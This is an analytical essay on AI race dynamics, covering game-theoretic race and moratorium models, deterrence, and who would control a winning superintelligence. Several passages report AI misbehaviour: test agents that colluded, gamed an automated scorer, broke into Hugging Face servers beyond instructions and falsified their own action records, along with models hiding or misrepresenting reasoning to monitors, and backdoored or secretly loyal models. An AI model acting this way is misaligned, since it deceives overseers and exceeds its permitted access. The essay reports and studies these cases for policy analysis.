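In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these rough guesses gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works and a 17% chance of a dangerous confrontation in which China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4).

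An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nuclear-style deterrence would fail because the first state to have AGI would gain a nearly endless monopoly and the loser would have no chance to retaliate. Each side would therefore want to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before the other did.

That conclusion follows only if the first system is decisive. The loser can still retaliate if its submarines and mobile launchers survive, as Fearon expects. The argument also leaves out the period before either side has finished, which is when MAIM is supposed to work. But it is right that MAIM offers no protection once somebody has a decisive system. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck would be able to prevent the strike. The fear of sabotage could therefore make the front-runner hurry instead of holding back.

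### A leader that has to hide

The case for racing assumes that the first builder will be able to finish and use its system. If rivals can sabotage the project, the builder needs a lead longer than the delays they cause. An attack that set the leader back three months would cut a six-month lead in half, and a second such attack would eliminate it. Delaney notes that if the US government expected China to attack and expected to back down itself, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

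A hidden project would struggle to keep its lead. It could not sell its best model or advertise its results to investors and recruits, and it would have to do without the largest data centres, because rivals already know where they are. Secrecy could also provoke the attack it was meant to avoid. If a leading laboratory suddenly stopped publishing research and releasing models, its rivals might assume that it was close to superintelligence. An attack can also drive a project into hiding. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons programme in secret.

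The leader might also attack. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The inequality suggests a reason. A state that already has AGI knows more about what the technology can do, and could use it to find and disrupt other projects, which raises s. To keep its monopoly, though, it would have to stop every country that was close behind, including any with nuclear weapons.

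## How a decisive prize encourages racing and cuts safety

A government or company that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest can also hurry, by testing its systems less or starting the next training run before anyone understands the last model. This improves its chance of finishing first but makes it more likely to lose control of what it builds, and the rest of the world shares that risk.

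### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off, which later researchers have built on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

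A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If teams believe the winner will gain a decisive lead, e moves towards 1, because the loser would be in the winner's power. A second number, µ, measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally able, the most reckless one wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

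In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so it gains ε·s·e/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(2e). With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1.

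If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, c, it sets its safety level at s = c/(1 + e), so weaker teams take more risk. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team sets its safety level at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability. If it chose a higher level, the weaker team would gain by reducing its own safety to overtake.

Suppose µ and e are both 1, team A has a capability of 0.8, and team B has a capability of 0.5. Team A wins in every case, but only narrowly in the last.

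| What the teams know | A's safety | B's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Their own capability | 0.4 | 0.25 | 60% |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 0 | 70% |

The last row depends on how close the teams are. If B's capability were only 0.1, A could choose a safety level of 0.7, and the chance of disaster would fall to 30%.

The formulas also give the average risk across all the capabilities the teams might have.

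| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity halved | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Ability matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team rarely wins against several rivals. With the importance of ability (µ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

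Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. In their model, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it is then worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how much capability matters relative to risk-taking (µ) and on the enmity between teams (e). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all read one another's benchmark scores, which are within a few points. Their situation is close to the case in which a team learns that a rival is right behind it, although secret models make this less certain.

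The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that every precaution slows development, but some safety work also improves the product, since customers want a system that does what they ask. It also assumes that the competitor with a slightly higher score always wins.

### Luck and information

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that last assumption. In their version, a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

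1 / (1 + exp(−m·d))

The decisiveness of the race, m, measures how reliably a small lead wins it. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 99% of the time if m is 50. The value of the prize enters the model separately, through enmity.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States and Britain thought they could predict how long the work would take. American spending then rose steeply, and physicists kept their results secret instead of publishing them. But openness is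 only a rough measure of caution, and the United States had also entered the war by then, which may explain some of the change.

Luck also changes the result about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, those with similar capabilities take more risks, but those with very different capabilities can take fewer. When enmity is high, the added danger outweighs the benefit only if the race is decisive enough. In the main example, revealing capabilities makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

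A losing project may also cause a disaster, for instance during a test. Each state's precautions then slow it down just as much but protect it from only part of the danger. If both projects contribute equally to the risk, enmity is at its maximum, and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner could cause a disaster.

### A follower that can still win

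In these models everyone chooses once, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. A state that waits long enough learns to deploy the technology safely, unless its rival ends the race first.

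The follower's behavior depends largely on its enmity multiplied by the chance that its inferior technology would work. If this product is very low, neither state deploys anything until it is safe. In a middle range, the follower holds back while it is behind but deploys once it has caught up, so closing the gap adds to the danger. If the product is high, the follower risks deploying its inferior technology while it is still behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a capable and highly adversarial laggard as "willing to cut corners". In this case, closing the gap makes the race safer, because a state that has caught up can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

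Stafford and colleagues compare AI developers to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might get caught, and those far behind give up. A runner who is only somewhat behind can still win, but only by taking a shortcut.

China's public models were three to seven months behind the American ones in late 2026. Chip controls that only preserved this gap would keep China in the most dangerous position if its leaders thought that losing would be almost as bad as a disaster and that a slightly inferior system could still win. The danger would fall if China caught up or dropped far enough behind to stop trying. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as a guide to adjusting other countries' technology, and think reducing the enmity may be more effective.

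In the same model, safety research can backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, neither state uses the most powerful version if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17%, both always use it. A discovery that cut the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would help, because both states would already be using the powerful version. If enmity were higher, improvements would start to help at higher levels of risk, because both states would use the powerful version despite the greater danger.

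### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

People who think an AI race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes that description with a simple calculation.

Suppose two states can race to build superintelligence, and whoever builds it has a probability p of losing control of it. If the winner keeps control, it gains W and its rival loses W. If the winner loses control, everyone loses D. If neither state builds it, both get 0. If only one builds it, that state expects (1 − p)W − pD and its rival expects −(1 − p)W − pD. If both race and are equally likely to win, the possible gain and loss of W cancel out, and each expects −pD.

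A state that is sure its rival will stop should therefore race only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which means that

p < W / (W + D)

In the tables below, W is 10 and D is 100, so the threshold is about 9%. A's payoff comes first in each cell. If p is 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −14.5, 4.5 |
| A races | 4.5, −14.5 | −5, −5 |

If p is 20%, it becomes a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either could catch a hare alone:

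| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −28, −12 |
| A races | −12, −28 | −20, −20 |

A state does better by racing if its rival races, but neither wants to race if the other has stopped. An agreement to stop can therefore hold without punishment, as long as each side is confident that the other is keeping to it.

Both games assume that superintelligence is equally dangerous whether one state builds it or two states race for it. If racing itself causes much of the danger, the game may be chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose that p is 5% for a state building alone, with time to be careful, but 30% when both race:

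| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −14.5, 4.5 |
| A races | 4.5, −14.5 | −30, −30 |

Now each state wants to race if the other will stop, and to stop if the other will certainly race. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma turns into chicken once the danger of a mutual race exceeds 14.5%. In chicken, a state gains by convincing its rival that nothing will make it stop, for example by publicly committing huge sums. If both states commit this way, both race and get the worst outcome in the table.

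The more a state fears losing, the surer it must be that its rival will stop before it should stop too. In the stag hunt above, A should stop if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that B will. If losing were five times as bad, A would need to be 67% sure. A decisive prize can therefore make two governments race out of fear, even when both would rather stop together. Fear of losing does not affect the threshold between the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, because a state whose rival has stopped has no loss to fear.

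The threshold also depends on how leaders compare winning with disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a stag hunt only when p is at least 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of a disaster at 10% or more. One reader replied that a leader might see superintelligence as a chance to escape ageing and death, which would make winning worth far more. For someone who valued winning as much as they feared disaster, the threshold would be 50%.

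In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and speeding up at the expense of safety. They expect the countries to speed up when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk. If the risk is larger, the countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Unlike the tables above, the model assumes that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI, so cooperating means going more slowly and carefully, not stopping.

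### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should conclude that the game is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They claim that a race would be extremely dangerous if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments knew this, but they do not claim that it would give such an advantage.

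Rivals might attack or sabotage the project, and the winner might lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive lead probably requires very rapid improvement, since rivals could otherwise copy the technology or interfere. Engineers would then have little time to check whether methods that controlled one generation of the system still worked on the next. A system able to overwhelm every army in the world could also overwhelm its owner's army. Katzke and Futerman also warn that even a controlled system could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

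A state that cares only about its own survival may still race. In one example, the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it does not build one, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. It therefore takes the smaller risk and builds the system. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back.

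In their example of a trust dilemma, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the last two numbers, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. That threshold depends entirely on the chosen payoffs, but it illustrates their point that monitoring need not be perfect when a race would be disastrous.

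A good reply is that a state with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety. In the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, the stronger team's safety does rise with its lead. But a state has to race to get that lead, and then has to stay willing to give some of it up. Katzke and Futerman also note that a rival might hold off attacking only if it thought it could still win, and in a race that close the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

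The argument is less convincing to someone who expects a decisive advantage but thinks the danger of losing control is low. With the payoffs used above, a government that estimates the danger at 2% is still in a prisoner's dilemma, unless it also fears an attack or a coup. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states mainly want security. A government that wanted to rule the world would value winning more and might race even if its rival had stopped.

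### When a pause serves self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for a state to prefer a moratorium. Their model, published in May, has four variables:

- Δ, the leader's advantage in capability.
- W, how much better it is to win than to lose safely, from 0 to 1.
- C, the cost of losing control, measured in multiples of the benefit of a safe win.
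- σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger σ is, the less a lead in capability affects who wins.

Each state either pauses, which removes the risk of disaster, or races, which makes the state faster but gives its system a 15% chance of causing a disaster. The 15% is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

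Let P be a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, let s be the safety of racing (0.85), and let B = (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much racing helps against a rival that has paused. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

C ≥ W·(1 − exp(−B))·(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

If its rival races, it does better to pause when

C ≥ s·W·(exp(B) − 1)·(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

When W is 1 and σ is 0.1, two equal rivals have thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both race. Between the thresholds they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If one state is ahead, it has less to gain from racing and the other has more.

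| Cost of losing control (C) | Equal rivals | Leader has an 88% chance of winning (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the case in which only the follower races "Subversion". The follower knows that the leader's caution has given it a chance. As in the model by Stafford and colleagues, the danger comes from a state that is behind but can still win.

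A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equal rivals drop to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing improves a state's chances less. Governments that believe superintelligence is close, achievable and decisive are therefore the hardest to persuade to pause, unless they also greatly fear losing control of it.

The model makes a pause look more attractive than a long ban would be, because if both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, but safely, so neither gives up its chance of the prize. A moratorium that postponed the benefits for decades would need a larger C to be worthwhile. The model also has only two states, which choose once and agree about the risk, and it leaves out elections and rivalries within each country.

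Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about losing control. They point to the open letters of 2023, the declaration 28 countries signed that year at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, and the network of AI safety institutes that followed. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Public concern is clearly widespread, but it is less clear that governments' estimates of C have risen enough to change their policies. Two of the seven researchers who built the model work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

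### Races against imagined rivals

In all these games, states act on what they believe about their rivals, and someone may have reasons to mislead them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) distinguishes the dangers of a race from those of talking about one. A race encourages developers to cut corners on safety. Talk of a race can help start one and make cooperation look naive, so the paper suggests describing AI in ways that encourage collaboration. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argues that belief in an AI arms race creates risks of its own.

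Technology companies have often promoted this belief. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a campaign website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

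Like Kyle Chan, an article in Transformer finds little sign that Beijing is aiming for AGI. China's AI Plus plan does not mention it, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. But some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The Transformer article is not neutral, since its writer has co-authored work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

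The race between companies is harder to dismiss. Abraham and colleagues report that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. The leading American laboratories overtake one another every few months. Governments may start racing too. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American AI Action Plan, about a race for dominance, had made it much harder to argue for safety rules in China.

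Fear of a rival's programme has driven governments before. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Three years later Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations suggested that it would not, but some of his colleagues remained uneasy until the first test. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and it had surrendered two months before the test, though the war with Japan continued. In 1947 Einstein said he would not have supported the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

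The Soviet Union deliberately encouraged a similar mistake in the 1950s. Premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped the United States would think it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed in this "missile gap" and expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when American officials discovered their mistake, the United States had 40 of these missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The Americans kept building anyway and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

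## Who would control the winning system

A government that races to stop a rival from winning assumes that it would control the winning system itself. But orders to an AI system come from particular people, such as a president, a chief executive or a few engineers with the right passwords, not from "the United States" or "OpenAI". The argument's last premise is that the owner keeps control and uses the advantage. Whether that is true depends on who those people are and whether the system obeys any of them.

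### Absorbing power instead of granting it

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the winning system would not obey anyone for long. He accepts that the first AGI might be strong enough to stop every other project, but denies that its builders would then be in charge. He argues that, unlike a tool, which gives power to whoever holds it, an AI that plans and acts for itself gains power itself, because people hand decisions over to it or because it takes them.

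Developers train a model instead of designing it line by line, so they can teach it to behave well but can't check that it has the goals they want. Almost any goal gives a model reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, much as companies that pursue only profit end up lobbying against regulation. Competition also pushes owners to supervise less, because a general who insists on approving every decision may lose to one who lets the AI decide.

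In a later paper, *Control Inversion*, Aguirre writes that meaningful control would require people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He compares the owner of a superintelligence to a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's speed. If the executive spends what feels like a day thinking over a report, seven weeks pass at the company.

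Nobody could supervise every decision such a company makes, but there are other kinds of control. Shareholders may meet only once a year, but they still have some control over a company through auditors and contracts. Similarly, trusted AI systems could monitor untrusted ones, but this works only if the monitors are honest and don't side with the systems they monitor. Aguirre accepts that there might be a safe route, in which developers start with mathematically verified systems and slowly extend their abilities. He thinks this would require the industry to reverse nearly all its current priorities.

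A perfectly obedient system would not be safe either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2020 distinction between explicit and delegated control. Under explicit control, a system follows instructions literally and may do harm that its owner never intended. Under delegated control, it does what it believes people would approve of without waiting for orders, so an owner who delegates everything has no control left. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control by degrees, and to systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

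### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reconstructs what happened.

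OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep each one isolated. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of its targets were impossible to break in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

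About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their instructions. Some also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the records they examined, all of them small tests.

The agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. But the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They acknowledge that they could not rule out being misled by the model. Anyone who uses AI systems to supervise other AI systems will face the same difficulty.

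Amodei wrote in September that the Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage, but that within 6 to 12 months an equally disobedient and more capable group of agents might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He has a commercial interest in criticising a rival, but he also disclosed that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

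The break-in at Hugging Face also bears on how fast a leader can go. An intelligence explosion would get its speed from AI systems doing research with little supervision. A leader that can't trust its agents must either check their work, which uses up part of its lead, or risk having them attack a target it didn't choose. A nuclear-armed rival might take a similar break-in for the start of a war.

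### Doubts inside the laboratories

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 24 November, reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

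An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither company disputed in its reply that the problem exists. Because the sources are anonymous, nobody can tell how many of their colleagues agree with them.

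Amodei thinks developers can keep control if they take enough time. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because models then could not plan or deceive well enough for researchers to study those dangers. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of losing control.

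Amodei and Aguirre both expect problems if AI development continues at its present pace, but they disagree about how much would have to change. The leading companies are only weeks apart, so no developer can spend a year or two on safety and still be first unless the others slow down too.

### Coups without accomplices

Even if researchers succeed in making the system do what its owner wants, somebody still has to decide what that is. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a handful of people could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy.

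Even dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policy, and any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, elite KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler no longer needs those people to cooperate.

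Replacing people with AI could make a plot much easier to keep secret. If a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance is 82%. Real plotters choose their accomplices carefully, so the first figure is too low, but they would still be safer with fewer of them. Unlike human officers, who each make their own moral judgment, copies of the same model also tend to behave alike, so a plotter who finds that one copy will obey has good evidence that the others will too.

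A head of state could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that put the leader's orders above the law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) gives the example of an automated drone army that carries out unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to. Amodei also warns that AI could work out intimate details of every citizen's life from information that is already widely available, a possibility that existing privacy law did not anticipate.

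Hidden loyalties would be harder to notice. An executive, engineer or foreign spy could train a model to behave normally but secretly serve one person. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the armed forces might eventually buy a model that had it. The plotter would not need to control every military system, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

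Ordinary tests may miss this kind of loyalty. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior.

A small group could also gain power by having much better AI than everybody else. It could use the AI to plan a coup, hack the networks that defenders depend on or design new weapons. Laboratories already keep some of their best systems to themselves. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its staff made heavy use of an unreleased model, "Model 2", which was noticeably better than its public models at many internal tasks. The company had no plans to release it. This improvement was smaller than others that year, and it is reasonable to test a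 model before deciding whether to sell it. But during an intelligence explosion, a model only a few months newer could be far stronger than anything available to the police, the courts or the legislature.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards against each of these dangers:

| Danger | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| AI that openly obeys one leader | Military and government AI must follow the law; several developers supply the armed forces |
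| Hidden loyalties | Outside experts audit models and training; strong security stops insiders from tampering |
| Exclusive access | Several independent bodies can use the best models; companies disclose what those models can do and how staff use them |

Developers would also train models to refuse to help anyone carry out a coup, including the developers' own executives. Some of these measures conflict with other aims. Giving more people access to the strongest model prevents a small group from having it to itself, but also gives spies and terrorists more chances to misuse it. A single national AI project would be easier to guard, but its director would have no competitors to limit their power.

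A model that refuses illegal orders is, by design, less obedient to its owner. It has to judge what is illegal, even in a constitutional crisis where two people may each claim to be the lawful president. Developers who are unsure whether their model's values are sound may hesitate to let it make that judgement, but without it the model will help anyone who has access to it.

In a comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader accepts that a successful coup would be some evidence that its leaders controlled their AI, but thinks that attempting a coup would also make it easier for a disobedient AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI with the operation, and could not easily bring in enough people to supervise it.

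### When a company rivals its government

The state and the company that built the system may also want different things. Aguirre expects a few giant companies to absorb much of social and economic life, and then either take over governments or be taken over by them.

The English East India Company is a precedent both for a company governing like a state and for a state taking control of such a company. By the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. Parliament had begun to regulate the company in 1773, in return for a loan that saved it from bankruptcy. The Crown took over its territories in 1858, after a rebellion the year before, but Indians gained no more say in who ruled them. The British state could eventually take control because the company needed its money, its navy and its legal permission to trade.

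American AI companies depend on the state in similar ways, and in 2026 the government had more leverage, as its June order to Anthropic showed. It could also turn to a competitor. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that within hours of Anthropic refusing the Pentagon's terms earlier in the year, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics thought the agreement could allow surveillance of American citizens. If only one company had a decisive system, the government could not turn to a competitor. It would have to accept the company's terms or seize the company, and by then it might be too late to seize it.

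If the company prevailed, citizens could still vote, but the government they elected could no longer overrule it. They might still live well. Amodei proposes universal basic income or investment accounts for everyone if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, partly funded by taxes on AI companies. But a company stronger than the state would pay those taxes only if it chose to.

If the government took over, elected politicians would control the system, which is an advantage over control by a board that answers to shareholders. Yet the same politicians would command the police, the army and the best AI, and a company could no longer refuse to help them spy on citizens. A government that earned its income from AI would also depend less on taxpayers. Some states funded by oil revenue have been able to ignore their citizens for a long time.

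### Allies and middle powers

Other countries would have no say in either case. The June order treated Anthropic's customers in Britain and Japan the same as those in China. It was soon lifted, but a hospital or bank that depended on the model would have had to replace it immediately.

British scientists helped to build the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the two countries would keep working together after the war. But in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Britain regained full cooperation only in 1958, after it had built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs.

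Few middle powers could build a competitive AI model, because they have too little compute to train one. Some control things the leader needs, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. They would have to trade these for a promise of access to the leader's AI before it found substitutes, and they would then rely on the leader to keep that promise. Countries with nothing the leader needs would depend on suppliers competing for their business. At present they can rent American models or download Chinese ones, but a decisive lead would remove that choice.

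An American company that had become more powerful than its government might treat foreigners no worse than Americans, since it would want customers everywhere. It might also sign agreements with foreign governments over Washington's objections. A state that controlled the system would be more likely to reserve the best version for its own military and attach political conditions to the use of other versions. American dominance might still be much better for Canada or South Korea than Chinese dominance, but it would end both countries' independence.

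### Whether a democratic victory is safer

People who want the United States to win usually reply that somebody will build the system, and that a democracy is the safest owner. Amodei makes a version of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he argues that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He supports controls on chip exports to China to help democracies do both.

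Amodei warns that a democratic winner could also misuse AI. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents, and he rules out mass surveillance and propaganda against their own people. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he finds autonomous weapons harder to judge. He worries mainly that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", the danger that *AI-enabled coups* describes. He thinks AI companies might abuse such power too.

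The Decoder reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. Anthropic does gain if governments trust it and restrict its Chinese rivals, but weeks after the essay it gave up Pentagon business rather than drop its restriction on domestic surveillance. The dispute also exposed a weakness in Amodei's proposal that democracies observe limits, since the elected government of the most powerful democracy refused to let a supplier set one.

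Democracy offers some protection because voters can remove a bad leader, courts can block orders, and newspapers can expose abuses. But courts rely on officials to obey rulings and newspapers rely on insiders to leak, and a government with enough AI would need fewer people who might do either. A decisive lead could also outlast any one government. If each election had a 5% chance of bringing in a leader who used the system to stay in power for good, the chance of this happening within ten elections would be about 40%. Safeguards that cut the risk to 1% per election would reduce the ten-election risk to about 10%. A democracy is still the safer winner, because an autocracy already has the entrenched rule that a democracy is trying to avoid, but much of that advantage depends on safeguards the democracy would have to put in place before it won.

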